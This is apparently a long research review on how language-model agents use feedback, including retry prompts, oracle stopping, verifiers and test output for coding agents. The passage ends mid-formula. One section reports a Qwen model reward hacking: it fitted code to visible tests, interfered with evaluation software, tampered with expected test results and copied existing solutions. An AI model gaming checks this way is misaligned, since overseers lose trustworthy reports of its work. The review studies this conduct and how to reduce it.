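One case from the GitLab website suggests that a specific lesson can help a lot. The agent had to add people to a project, but a link that appeared to be for adding team members only opened a help page. After eight attempts, the system recorded this in a lesson along with the steps for adding members. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without memory and succeeded in all eight with Hippo. Song and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often lessons work this well. They also didn't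 test whether a lesson of the same length about another website would have helped, which they could have done by swapping lessons between tasks.

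## How much improvement survives when feedback says only "wrong" or "try again"?

Agents that do about as well with irrelevant lessons as with real ones might also do well with no lesson at all. Experimenters can test this with a retry prompt, a message that asks for another attempt and gives no reason beyond, at most, "that was wrong". But a loop built on retry prompts can raise an agent's score in four different ways:

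- **Another sample.** A second attempt may succeed even if the model never sees the first.
- **The verdict.** The model learns that its last answer was wrong and can rule it out.
- **The history.** The model sees its earlier attempts and can build on them, or copy them.
- **An oracle stopping signal.** The software uses knowledge the agent lacks to end the loop as soon as an answer is correct, so the agent can't go on to spoil it.

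Common procedures combine these differently.

| Procedure | Another sample | Verdict | History | Oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several fresh attempts, most common answer wins | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fresh attempts until a checker accepts one | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Review your answer", for a fixed number of rounds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Try again", sent only after wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

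In the last procedure, "try again" means "wrong", because the agent reads it only after a mistake. Comparing this procedure with a single attempt varies all four things at once.

### How oracle stopping inflated self-correction

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and traced the gains to software that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school mathematics, multiple-choice common-sense questions, and questions about Wikipedia articles. The model answered, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

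| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, oracle stopping | Two rounds, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, Wikipedia | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, Wikipedia | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the oracle, every gain became a loss. To see why, let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is then

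a + (1 − a)·f − a·b.

Oracle stopping removes the last term, because the model never revises a right answer. Accuracy therefore cannot fall, however poor the revisions are.

Huang and colleagues replaced the models' revisions with random guesses. The common-sense questions had five options, so four remained after a wrong first answer, and two random guesses among them would find the right one half the time. For GPT-4, guessing would fix half of the 18% of answers that were wrong and raise accuracy to 91.0%, higher than the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its answers. For GPT-3.5, guessing reached 87.9%, slightly below the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

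GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round without the oracle. In the examples they print, Huang and colleagues prompt the model to "find problems with your answer" whether or not there are any. The model may have switched away from correct answers because the prompt implied they were wrong, which would explain part of the drop. They offer a similar explanation and add that the wrong options often looked relevant to the question.

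These results concern models from 2023, but self-review still compares poorly with repeated sampling in small models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared methods on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, giving each method the same number of generated tokens. No method did significantly better than repeated sampling. The six that did significantly worse all ask the model to judge or rewrite its own output. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest benefits for individual methods.

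### Fifteen attempts with a sound verifier

For some tasks, stopping at the first correct answer is realistic because a program can check an answer without having the solution. Such a program is a sound verifier if it accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used sound verifiers to test GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains:

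- Game of 24, where the model combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring, where it colours the points of a small network so that no two linked points match.
- Blocksworld, where it plans a series of moves to rearrange blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with obscured names.

The model had up to 15 rounds, and its prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Binary feedback indicated only that the previous answer was wrong. First-error feedback identified one fault, such as an expression that came to 12 instead of 24, and all-errors feedback listed every fault. In the resampling conditions, the software repeatedly sent the original prompt, without earlier answers or feedback, until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

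| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 as its own critic | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Binary feedback | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| First-error feedback | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| All-errors feedback | Not run | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| 15 resamples with verifier | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 resamples with verifier | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
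| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Binary feedback and 15 resamples both provide extra samples and a stopping signal, so the difference between them measures the joint effect of telling the model its answer was wrong and showing it that answer again. Across all four domains, GPT-4 solved 144 of the 400 problems with binary feedback and 145 with resampling, so the two together brought no overall benefit. The differences within single domains, up to 8 points in either direction, could easily be due to chance.

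Extra samples without a verifier were not enough either. Choosing the most common of 15 answers did about as well as a single attempt. GPT-4 was also a poor substitute for the verifier because it often rejected correct work. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the information in critiques matters less than earlier papers claimed, and that the model mainly supplies ideas for the verifier to check. Three of the domains fit this conclusion, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 clearly used the content of the feedback. Naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, a difference far too large to be chance, while 25 resamples reached only 72%.

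The same kind of feedback did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 might be told that the "succumb" action requires "pain" to be true. Perhaps GPT-4 could use an error report to fix a plan only when the words had familiar meanings. But its success rate in this domain was so low that it may have understood the reports and still been unable to find a plan.

### Why the resampling baseline has to be measured

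Researchers might hope to calculate the benefit of extra attempts without running them. GPT-4 solved 5% of the Game of 24 problems in one attempt. If every problem had a 5% chance of success on each try, 15 tries would solve

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

Stechly and colleagues observed 28%. The calculation fails because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose GPT-4 has a one-in-six chance on 30 of the 100 problems and no chance on the other 70. The average is still 5%, but 15 tries solve only 30 × (1 − (5/6)¹⁵) ≈ 28 problems, since tries on the impossible ones are wasted. Any spread in difficulty lowers the result, because extra tries add little on problems that are easy or very hard.

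Two groups are too simple a picture, as they predict only 30% after 25 tries, compared with the observed 42%. The starting figure is also uncertain, because it rests on five solved problems. A uniform chance of 2.2% would predict 28% after 15 tries and 43% after 25, close to what happened, and five successes on the first try would then have been fairly lucky but not extraordinary. The other domains provide stronger evidence that difficulty varies:

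| Domain | One attempt | Predicted after 15, equal difficulty | Observed after 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | Over 99% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% |

Luck can't plausibly explain the gap in Blocksworld, where a model with a 40% chance on every problem would have left almost none unsolved.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about feedback. In the Game of 24, binary feedback appears to raise the score by 31 points compared with one attempt, but to lower it by 18 points compared with the calculated 54%. Compared with 15 actual resamples, it added 8 points. Only this last comparison keeps the number of attempts and the stopping rule the same.

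### What a bare verdict adds for newer models

Unlike GPT-4, some later models do better when told whether their answers are correct. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares repeated submission with and without verdicts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated submission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. The results are cumulative solve rates, which normally count a question as solved once any submission is right. If they do so here, the extra attempts account for the 9.3 points and the verdicts for most of the remaining 15.9. Some of the exam's questions are multiple choice, though, so models could have gained simply by ruling out rejected options.

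Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, isolated the effect of the verdict by having every model revise exactly once, with no signal about when to stop. They took answers to 500 hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash make four flawed copies of each, each with a different type of error, such as naming the wrong software library. Either Gemini 3 Flash or the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the 2,000 flawed answers, with or without simulated user feedback. A stronger model judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

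| What the reviser learned | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request to improve | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That a problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Both models improved about a third as much with the bare verdict as with full feedback. That share is approximate because the researchers tested the two weaker messages on only 400 answers each, and elsewhere they give 42.7% for Qwen3-8B without feedback. Every answer also contained an error, so the verdict was always true and the experiment could not detect the harm that Huang and colleagues saw when a model looked for problems in correct work.

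A bare verdict kept more of the gain in *GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark in which models write descriptions of networks that must satisfy given constraints. With three rounds, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.749 with plain retries, 0.795 with a pass/fail verdict, 0.802 when it also learned the category of the failure, and 0.810 with full details. The verdict alone produced 75% of the gain that full details produced over plain retries. However, the plain retries had no verifier. A verifier lets the software keep a graph that passes, so some of this gain may have come from stopping at the right time.

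### Real complaints and the judge's preferences

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints when it read them and 70% when it revised from the conversation alone. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with the complaints and 26% without them. The judge's decisions on these cases agreed only weakly with a human annotator's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

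The scoring also favored the reviser that had read the complaint, because the judge checked whether the revision addressed that complaint. A model trying to satisfy the user and a model trying to repair a fault would both have scored well. The inserted errors are a better test of whether feedback helps a model find a fault, because they made the answer wrong regardless of what any user wanted.

When the judge instead compared two revisions of the same flawed answer, its ratings no longer showed a benefit from feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash, it preferred the revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judging model was worse at recognising repairs it could not have made unaided, and that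 it tended to favour changes in style. An experimenter who relied on such a judge could conclude that the content of feedback was useless when it had corrected the answer.

### A label, the true answer and a reasoned critique

The content of feedback should matter most on problems that a model can't solve by retrying. To find such problems, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, took three Qwen models that they had already trained on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, and selected the training problems on which a model had failed all four attempts. They then showed the model each failed solution with one of three messages: a label marking it incorrect, the label plus the true answer, or a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o. The table gives the share of these problems for which at least one revision was correct.

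| Model | Share of problems failed | Label only | Label and true answer | Reasoned critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |

Giving the models the true answer made surprisingly little difference, even though they could have been marked correct by copying it. A model would have had reason to copy it whether it was pursuing the right answer or approval. These models seem to have largely failed to use the message, perhaps because they kept to their own calculation when they couldn't see how to reach the stated result.

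The critiques worked far better, but the comparison does not show that they did so because they diagnosed the error. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the critique goes through the faulty steps and then gives the correct method and final answer. The model may have learned what it had done wrong or followed GPT-4o's outline of a solution.

The benefit of the label alone is also uncertain, because the experiment had no condition in which the model made fresh attempts without the label. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has an 81% chance of failing four times in a row and a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in the next four attempts. Success on 7% to 11% of the problems could therefore have come from the extra attempts alone.

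Zhang and colleagues then built these revisions into a training method, Critique-GRPO. When all of a model's first attempts at a problem fail, the model reads a critique and revises them, and the algorithm updates the weights using the first attempts and a selection of the revisions. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 41.2% on eight benchmarks after training without critiques, 44.6% with only right-or-wrong labels, 45.3% with labels and true answers, and 47.1% with reasoned critiques. Training with only labels thus gave more than half the improvement that reasoned critiques did, but the labels can't account for all of that gain, because the method also added extra attempts at the hardest problems and gave more weight to unlikely correct solutions.

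### Training a model to respond to "try again"

Fresh attempts help little when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If it gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9, five independent attempts will all repeat that answer 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A verdict of "wrong" could be especially valuable here because it would signal that the model should try something else.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, found that training can make models worse at improving after such feedback. Reinforcement learning on single answers concentrates a model's probability on a few responses. After such training, in about 70% of cases where a model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. An agent that wanted either to be right or to win approval would have reason to abandon a rejected answer, so this behaviour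 fits neither aim.

They then trained small Qwen and Llama models with up to five attempts per problem. After each wrong answer, the software added the words "Try Again" to the prompt, and a correct answer ended the episode. The training reward for an episode solved at attempt t was

R = γᵗ − λ·(1 − E/T),

where T is the number of attempts made and E is the number of different answers among them. The first term shrinks with each attempt because γ is less than 1, and the second is a penalty for repetition, with λ setting its size.

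A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved 88.5% of the mathematics problems within five attempts after this training, compared with 79.7% after ordinary single-answer training. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 85.1% to 93.0%. The benefit did not always carry over to other subjects. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia questions instead, adding "Try Again" lowered success on school mathematics from 89.1% to 85.0%.

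Liu and colleagues tested whether the feedback phrase itself helped by comparing training and evaluation over five attempts with the phrase and with a blank in its place. The phrase raised peak performance by over 8%, and its exact wording made little difference. This suggests that the models gained something from being told they were wrong, beyond the chance to answer again. But training penalized repeated answers, so the models may have learned only to change their answer after "Try Again", without getting better at identifying the error.

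### When exact feedback is not enough

A verifier can instead report every fault exactly, the opposite extreme from a bare verdict. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model this kind of feedback on short writing tasks with rules a program could check, such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed all remaining violations, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

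Across three kinds of task, the average success rates of 19 models ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two strongest models acted on the reports almost perfectly, but many others did not, and model size didn't reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B reached only 56.0%. Better first drafts can't explain Llama's lead, because it finished at least 42.5 points ahead of three other models of 9 to 14 billion parameters when they all revised the same drafts. One larger Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when told to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20.

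None of the conditions gave only a verdict, so the study doesn't show how much the detail in the feedback added, but it does isolate the effect of keeping earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. Models that failed often repeated an earlier draft word for word, and did so in 84.8% of the failed runs on the word-count tasks. Jiang and colleagues took runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had started repeating itself and continued each one from the same draft and report, once with the earlier drafts and feedback and once without them.

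Removing the history raised the rate at which the next draft escaped the repetition by 42.2 percentage points for Llama and 49.2 for GLM. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM. In other models and tasks, the change in escape rate ranged from −60.6 to +36.0 points. Old attempts can evidently keep one model repeating itself and help another avoid it. Comparing a verdict plus history with fresh attempts, as Stechly and colleagues did, could therefore miss a benefit from the verdict if the history does harm.

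## Do coding agents learn from execution output or from the verdict?

When a program fails a test, the agent that wrote it usually receives details along with the verdict, such as the input that caused the failure, the program's output and the location of any crash. If the agent then improves, it may have used these details, or it may have needed only to know that it had failed.

### What running a program returns

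For the faulty `total` function, which stops adding one item too early, the software might return any of the following.

| Output | Example | What the run establishes | What somebody had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or syntax error | "Line 3: invalid syntax" | The program breaks a rule of the language | Nothing specific to the task |
| Stack trace (the chain of calls that led to a crash) | "IndexError in line 4, called from line 9" | Where the program crashed | The input |
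| Actual value | "`total([1, 2, 3])` returned 3" | What the program does with this input | The input |
| Expected value | "Expected 6" | Nothing | The right answer |
| Timeout | "Execution took too long" | The program did not finish within the limit | The input and the limit |
| Verdict | "Fail" | The actual and expected values differ | The input and the right answer |

The actual value is a fact about the program, but the expected value is the test author's claim about the task. If the author added up the list wrongly and expected 5, a correct program would produce the message "returned 6, expected 5". The program did return 6, but the message would wrongly imply that the program is incorrect. An agent could catch the mistake by adding up the numbers itself, but its program would still have to return 5 to pass.

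Real test suites contain mistakes of this kind. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) turned code changes from GitHub projects into training tasks for coding agents and took the tests from the same changes. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the written instructions, and some required the program to reproduce a typo. The team built an automated judge to find such tasks and compared its judgements with human labels. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 91% to 95% for whether the instructions were clear, but only 75% to 81% for whether the tests matched the instructions.

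A verdict of "pass" can also be wrong, because the tests cover only some inputs. Suppose half of an agent's programs are right, and all of those pass the tests, along with a fifth of the wrong ones. The probability that a passing program is right is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, while a failing program is always wrong. Adding tests would make "pass" more reliable and give the agent more failures to learn from, so an experiment that varies the number of tests changes both the verdict and the content of the feedback.

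### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Early systems gave models the results of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a piece of code. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two such systems from 2023, Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues) and Self-Debug (Chen and others). Both papers found it crucial to add the model's own analysis of the error to the prompt, so test results alone were apparently not enough for the models of that time.

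But an analysis takes computation that could have been used to write another program. According to Gehring and colleagues, Olausson and others showed in 2024 that writing independent programs was competitive with repairing faulty ones. Only large models gave effective feedback on errors, and repeated rounds of repair did not help. Kapoor and others found in the same year that writing independent programs worked better than Reflexion and another repair system when each had the same number of samples.

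Before training their models to use test results, Gehring and colleagues also saw little benefit from them. GPT-4o solved 25.3% of a set of competitive programming problems when it wrote three independent programs, and 24.3% when it could revise its program up to twice after reading test results. Some recent models are much better at following error reports. For example, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected nearly every violation in Jiang and colleagues' writing tasks.

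### Test results from an unrelated program

*RLEF* stands for reinforcement learning from execution feedback. The method trains a model to revise programs in a loop:

1. The model reads a programming problem and writes a program.
2. The software runs the program on public tests. Half or more of the evaluation problems have only one, though a single test can contain several cases.
3. If the program fails, the software adds the failing input to the prompt, with the expected and actual output, a stack trace or a timeout message, and asks for another try.
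4. The loop ends when a program passes the public tests or the model has written three programs.
5. Private tests, which the model never sees, help determine the reward: +1 if the final program passes every public and private test, and −1 otherwise.

The model receives the public test results as text. Training then updates its weights using a verdict that also depends on the private tests. The private tests are included because, if the public tests alone determined the reward, the model could learn to copy the expected output from the feedback into its next program.

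One of the printed examples shows how the details might help. The problem gives the two ends of a range and asks for the largest remainder from dividing one number in the range by another that is no larger. For the range from 8 to 26, the model's first program returned 13, but the right answer was 12. Its second program tried every possible divisor, which was far too slow for ranges up to a billion, and the software reported a timeout. A bare "wrong" would not have told the model that the program was too slow. The third program used a short formula and passed.

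Gehring and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models this way. The table gives the share of test problems solved, in percent.

| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three programs with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 70 billion parameters, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

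After training, both models did much better with the loop than with independent programs. They might have learned to read the test results or to write more varied guesses.

To find out, the researchers gave the trained models random feedback. For each problem, they picked a different problem, ran one of its incorrect solutions on that problem's public tests, and showed the model the resulting errors. If none of the incorrect solutions failed those tests, they ran a placeholder program that produced a "not implemented" error. They still told the model that its code had failed, but the inputs, outputs and traces came from a different program run on a different problem. The loop still ended as soon as the model's program passed the public tests for its own problem.

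Random feedback clearly impaired repairs in both models. It lowered the chance that a single run ended in a correct program, and the loss grew as the researchers allowed more attempts. With true feedback, that chance kept rising with more attempts. But random feedback only slightly lowered the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded. Gehring and colleagues infer that, with random feedback, the models fell back on producing a series of different candidate programs.

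This is good evidence that the trained models used the content of the test results. A wrong program was followed by a failure message in both conditions, so the verdict can't explain the difference between the conditions.

However, the stopping rule gave the models true information even in the random condition. They were asked for another attempt only when the last program had failed, and the software protected a passing program from further edits. The random condition therefore combined a true verdict with false details. Its small effect over ten runs shows that extra attempts, a true verdict and stopping once a program passes can achieve a lot together, but not how much each contributes.

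The false details may also have done harm, as swapped reflections can. The experiment needed a third condition, in which the model was told only that its program had failed, to separate that harm from the effect of losing the correct details.

A separate experiment comes close to this condition but also removes the verdict. The researchers trained the smaller model without any test results, always asking it for two more programs with the words "Give it another try". It solved 10.9% of the test problems, the same as after training to write a single program, compared with 16.0% after the usual training. The request followed correct and incorrect programs alike, so it carried no verdict, and the model could replace a correct program with a faulty one. The loss of about five points reflects the combined effect of removing the details, the verdict and the stopping rule.

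Gehring and colleagues also gave the trained models more detail by running each program on 20 tests and reporting up to eight failures. The larger model's score on the test problems rose from 38.0% to 41.2%, but the smaller model's fell from 16.0% to 14.4%. The larger model's gain could have come from the extra failures it read or from a stricter stopping rule, which accepted fewer wrong programs.

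### Bare verdicts and test output compared

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison with a bare verdict that *RLEF* lacks. It gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5) faulty Python programs, each with one of six kinds of feedback, and counted how many they repaired on the first try. A later edition has 572 tasks, some from short exercises (HumanEval) and others from larger projects (CoderEval and SWE-bench Verified).

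| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict: "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Warnings from pylint, a tool that inspects code without running it | 49.2% |
| Comments from a language model that has not seen the solution | 48.8% |
| Test output | 57.9% |
| Comments from a language model that has seen the solution | 62.9% |
| Verdict, warnings, test output and informed comments together | 63.6% |

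Test output raised the success rate by 4.8 points over the bare verdict. The gain was small, but every model did better with test output on all three groups of tasks, so the content of the output seems to matter. The verdict's own effect is unknown, because models asked to improve their code were always told that it was wrong.

In a second experiment, the models had up to three rounds of repair. The average advantage of test output grew from 4.6 points in the first round to 7.4 in the third, and it grew for all five models on all three groups of tasks. One likely reason is that the test output changes when the program does, while "The code is wrong" is the same every time.

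But the same tests supplied the feedback and decided whether a repair counted as correct. A model could have improved its score by reading the expected values and writing a program that fits only those cases. *RLEF* guards against this with private tests.

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study on the original 394 tasks. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% of the programs after a bare verdict and 60.4% after test output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 62.5% and 66.6%. On the short exercises, test output gave GPT-4o no advantage (78.7%, compared with 79.3% for the verdict), but on project code it raised the rate from 35.7% to 42.1%. Perhaps a model can find the fault in a short function by reading it, whereas code that depends on the rest of a project is harder to check without running it.

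The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to plant 50 logical errors in Java programs. The same model repaired 43 of the programs after a bare verdict and 41 after test output, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Java tests checked whether a condition was true, so failure reports gave little information about what the program had returned. If the Python models benefited from such details, test reports without them should help no more than a verdict, as happened here. This evidence is weak, because the model may have found its own errors easy to recognise, and the high success rates left little room for test output to help.

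*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) combined three levels of test output (none, some tests or all tests) with three levels of written comment (none, novice or expert). All nine combinations also included compiler messages. GPT-4o wrote the comments. Its novice comments mostly restated the other feedback, while its expert comments compared the program with a correct solution. The table gives the percentage of 1,140 problems that each of three models, out of the 21 tested, solved within ten rounds.

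| Feedback besides compiler messages | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| Some tests | 60.3 | 56.2 | 37.7 |
| All tests | 70.5 | 64.8 | 37.5 |
| All tests and novice comments | 72.5 | 70.8 | 48.2 |
| Expert comments | 89.7 | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| All tests and expert comments | 92.5 | 91.8 | 83.1 |

With compiler messages alone, all three models stayed at their first-attempt scores. A Python program can be valid and still give wrong answers, so a model rarely learned from these messages that anything was wrong. The first row is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what details add, since adding test output also added a verdict. The improvement from some tests to all tests is ambiguous in the way described earlier, because the fuller set reported more failures and also caught wrong programs that had passed the smaller set.

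DeepSeek-Coder gained almost nothing from raw test output, but the share of problems it solved rose by 10.7 points when GPT-4o's novice comments accompanied the full results. The comments without test output brought no gain, so GPT-4o's reading of the code is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-Coder seems to have needed the test results in a form it could use. An experiment that found no benefit from raw output could therefore be measuring a model's difficulty in reading that output rather than a preference for verdicts.

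The expert comments helped far more than test output, but they came from a model that had seen the answer. Their advantage shows how much privileged information helps, as do the results from Yen and colleagues' critic, which had access to the rubric.

### Judging code without running it

In *FeedbackEval*, pylint's warnings and the comments of a language model that had not seen the solution led to fewer repairs than the verdict alone, even though they contained more information. Both kinds of feedback came from reading the program without running it.

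Dai and colleagues give an example in which a program passed one argument too many to a function. A trace in the test output identified the mismatch, and the model fixed it. Pylint reported unused arguments, and the model made a partial correction that left the fault in place. When the uninformed reviewer made suggestions about encryption keys and compatibility, the model wrote a more complicated program with the same fault.

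The poor results may be due to irrelevant or mistaken advice. They may also be due to the fact that a list of warnings doesn't necessarily show that the program fails. A model given only complaints about style might reasonably treat the program as working code that needs tidying. Testing the same warnings with "The code is wrong" added would help separate these explanations.

On the SWE-bench tasks, however, which come from real bug reports, the uninformed reviewer's feedback worked about as well as the bare verdict. In Lalonde and colleagues' Java experiment, GPT-4o-mini fixed 47 of 50 programs that would not compile when it read the compiler's messages, and 46 when it learned only that the code was wrong. Most of these faults were syntax errors, which the compiler identifies reliably and the model could evidently find on its own.

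Judges that only read code have another weakness when their verdicts serve as training rewards. For web pages, the Qwen Team report that a model can exploit such judges by writing longer answers. They found that a judge that clicks through the finished page in a browser is harder to exploit, because its scores depend on what the page does. Still, unit tests are not always better than a judge that reads the code, because they cover only a small part of what a user wants and the judge can assess qualities that no test covers.

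### Scores, summaries and full records

Test output for a short function fits in a few lines, but a longer task can produce far more output than a model can read at once. Someone then has to decide whether the agent should receive a score, a summary or the full record.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Meta-Harness*, using a coding agent that improves harnesses. A harness is the code that controls what a language model stores, retrieves and sees. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote a harness for a model that classified texts, such as descriptions of criminal cases. The agent could always read its earlier harnesses and their scores.

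| Additional feedback | Median accuracy of the harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Summaries by a language model | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Full records of each run | 50.0 | 56.7 |

A score is a graded verdict, and here it was much less useful alone than with the records. The summaries also described what had happened but hardly changed the median, so an explanation alone can't account for the gain from full records. Lee and colleagues argue that summaries often leave out what an agent needs to trace a failure back to an earlier decision. Zhao and colleagues also found that agents depended more on complete records than on short lessons. But the records contained far more text than the summaries, and the study didn't test records from an unrelated task, which would have shown whether the agent needed records from the same task.

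A shorter report can work well if it contains the right information. In *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini write and revise a program that drives a simulated race car. After each revision, software adjusted the program's numerical settings to imitate a human driver, then ran the program in the simulator. The model received either the complete table of what happened at each step, the results of an analysis, or no information from the drive.

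The analysis came from test code rather than a written critique. Before seeing the drive, GPT-5-mini wrote code to test whether the car behaved as it should, and the software ran this code on the table. One test showed that the car was off the track in 74 of 1,000 steps and steered back towards the centre in only 14.9% of them. The model then added a rule to steer more strongly when the car was off the track.

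Without feedback from the drive, the program's driving score collapsed as it was revised. With either kind of feedback, the program eventually reached a high score. With the full table, the score dropped to 415 at the second revision, while with the analysis it stayed above 839 throughout. The analysis also required about a quarter as much input text. These results come from one driving task and may partly reflect luck in the sequence of revisions.

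The analysis combined measurements of the program with verdicts. In one line, a setting meant to slow the car when its wheels slipped had an average value of 0.172909, but a negative value was expected, so the test was marked as failed. That verdict depended on GPT-5-mini's own expectation, and such expectations can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model may assume steering should always counter the car's rotation, but an expert may steer with the rotation in a sharp turn. No condition gave the model the verdicts without the measurements, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the revisions steadier.

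### Fixing the program or passing the test

An agent may read test output carefully to repair the program or merely to pass the tests. Letting the agent edit the tests can help distinguish these aims. An agent that treats a failed test as evidence has little reason to change the test unless the test is wrong, while an agent that is only trying to pass has a reason to change it whenever that is easier than repairing the program.

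The Qwen Team looked for such behaviour in one of its models' attempts at software tasks. An automated review found that the model had fitted its program too closely to visible tests in 30.0% of attempts, interfered with the evaluation software in 8.3%, and tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.7%. In another 4.3%, it retrieved an existing solution.

These figures suggest that the model sometimes pursued the verdict at the expense of the task, although the review classified only actions, and an agent might edit a test because the test is out of date. The shortcuts often failed. The model solved 60.0% of its tasks overall, but only 47.3% when it tampered with expected results and 41.5% when it interfered with the evaluation software. It may have used these two shortcuts mainly on tasks it found hard. When it retrieved a solution, it solved 72.3%.

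The team then removed unsuitable tasks from the training data and monitored the model's behaviour during training. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all tasks, the overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, even though the model solved about 50% more tasks without cheating. Someone who saw only the pass/fail verdicts would have concluded that the model had become worse at programming.

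## What happens when good and bad labels are swapped in training?

A pass/fail verdict used as a training reward makes the model more or less likely to write similar text again. A verdict can also be added to the training text as a label, so that the model learns which kind of text goes with which label. Swapping "good" and "bad" has very different effects in these two kinds of training.

### Training on labelled outputs

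Label-conditioned training has three steps:

1. An evaluator judges each output, and the software attaches a tag such as "good" or "bad".
2. The model learns to predict each output from its task and its tag.
3. When somebody uses the model, the software supplies the "good" tag, and the model writes the sort of text that followed this tag in training.

Step 2 minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x, c),

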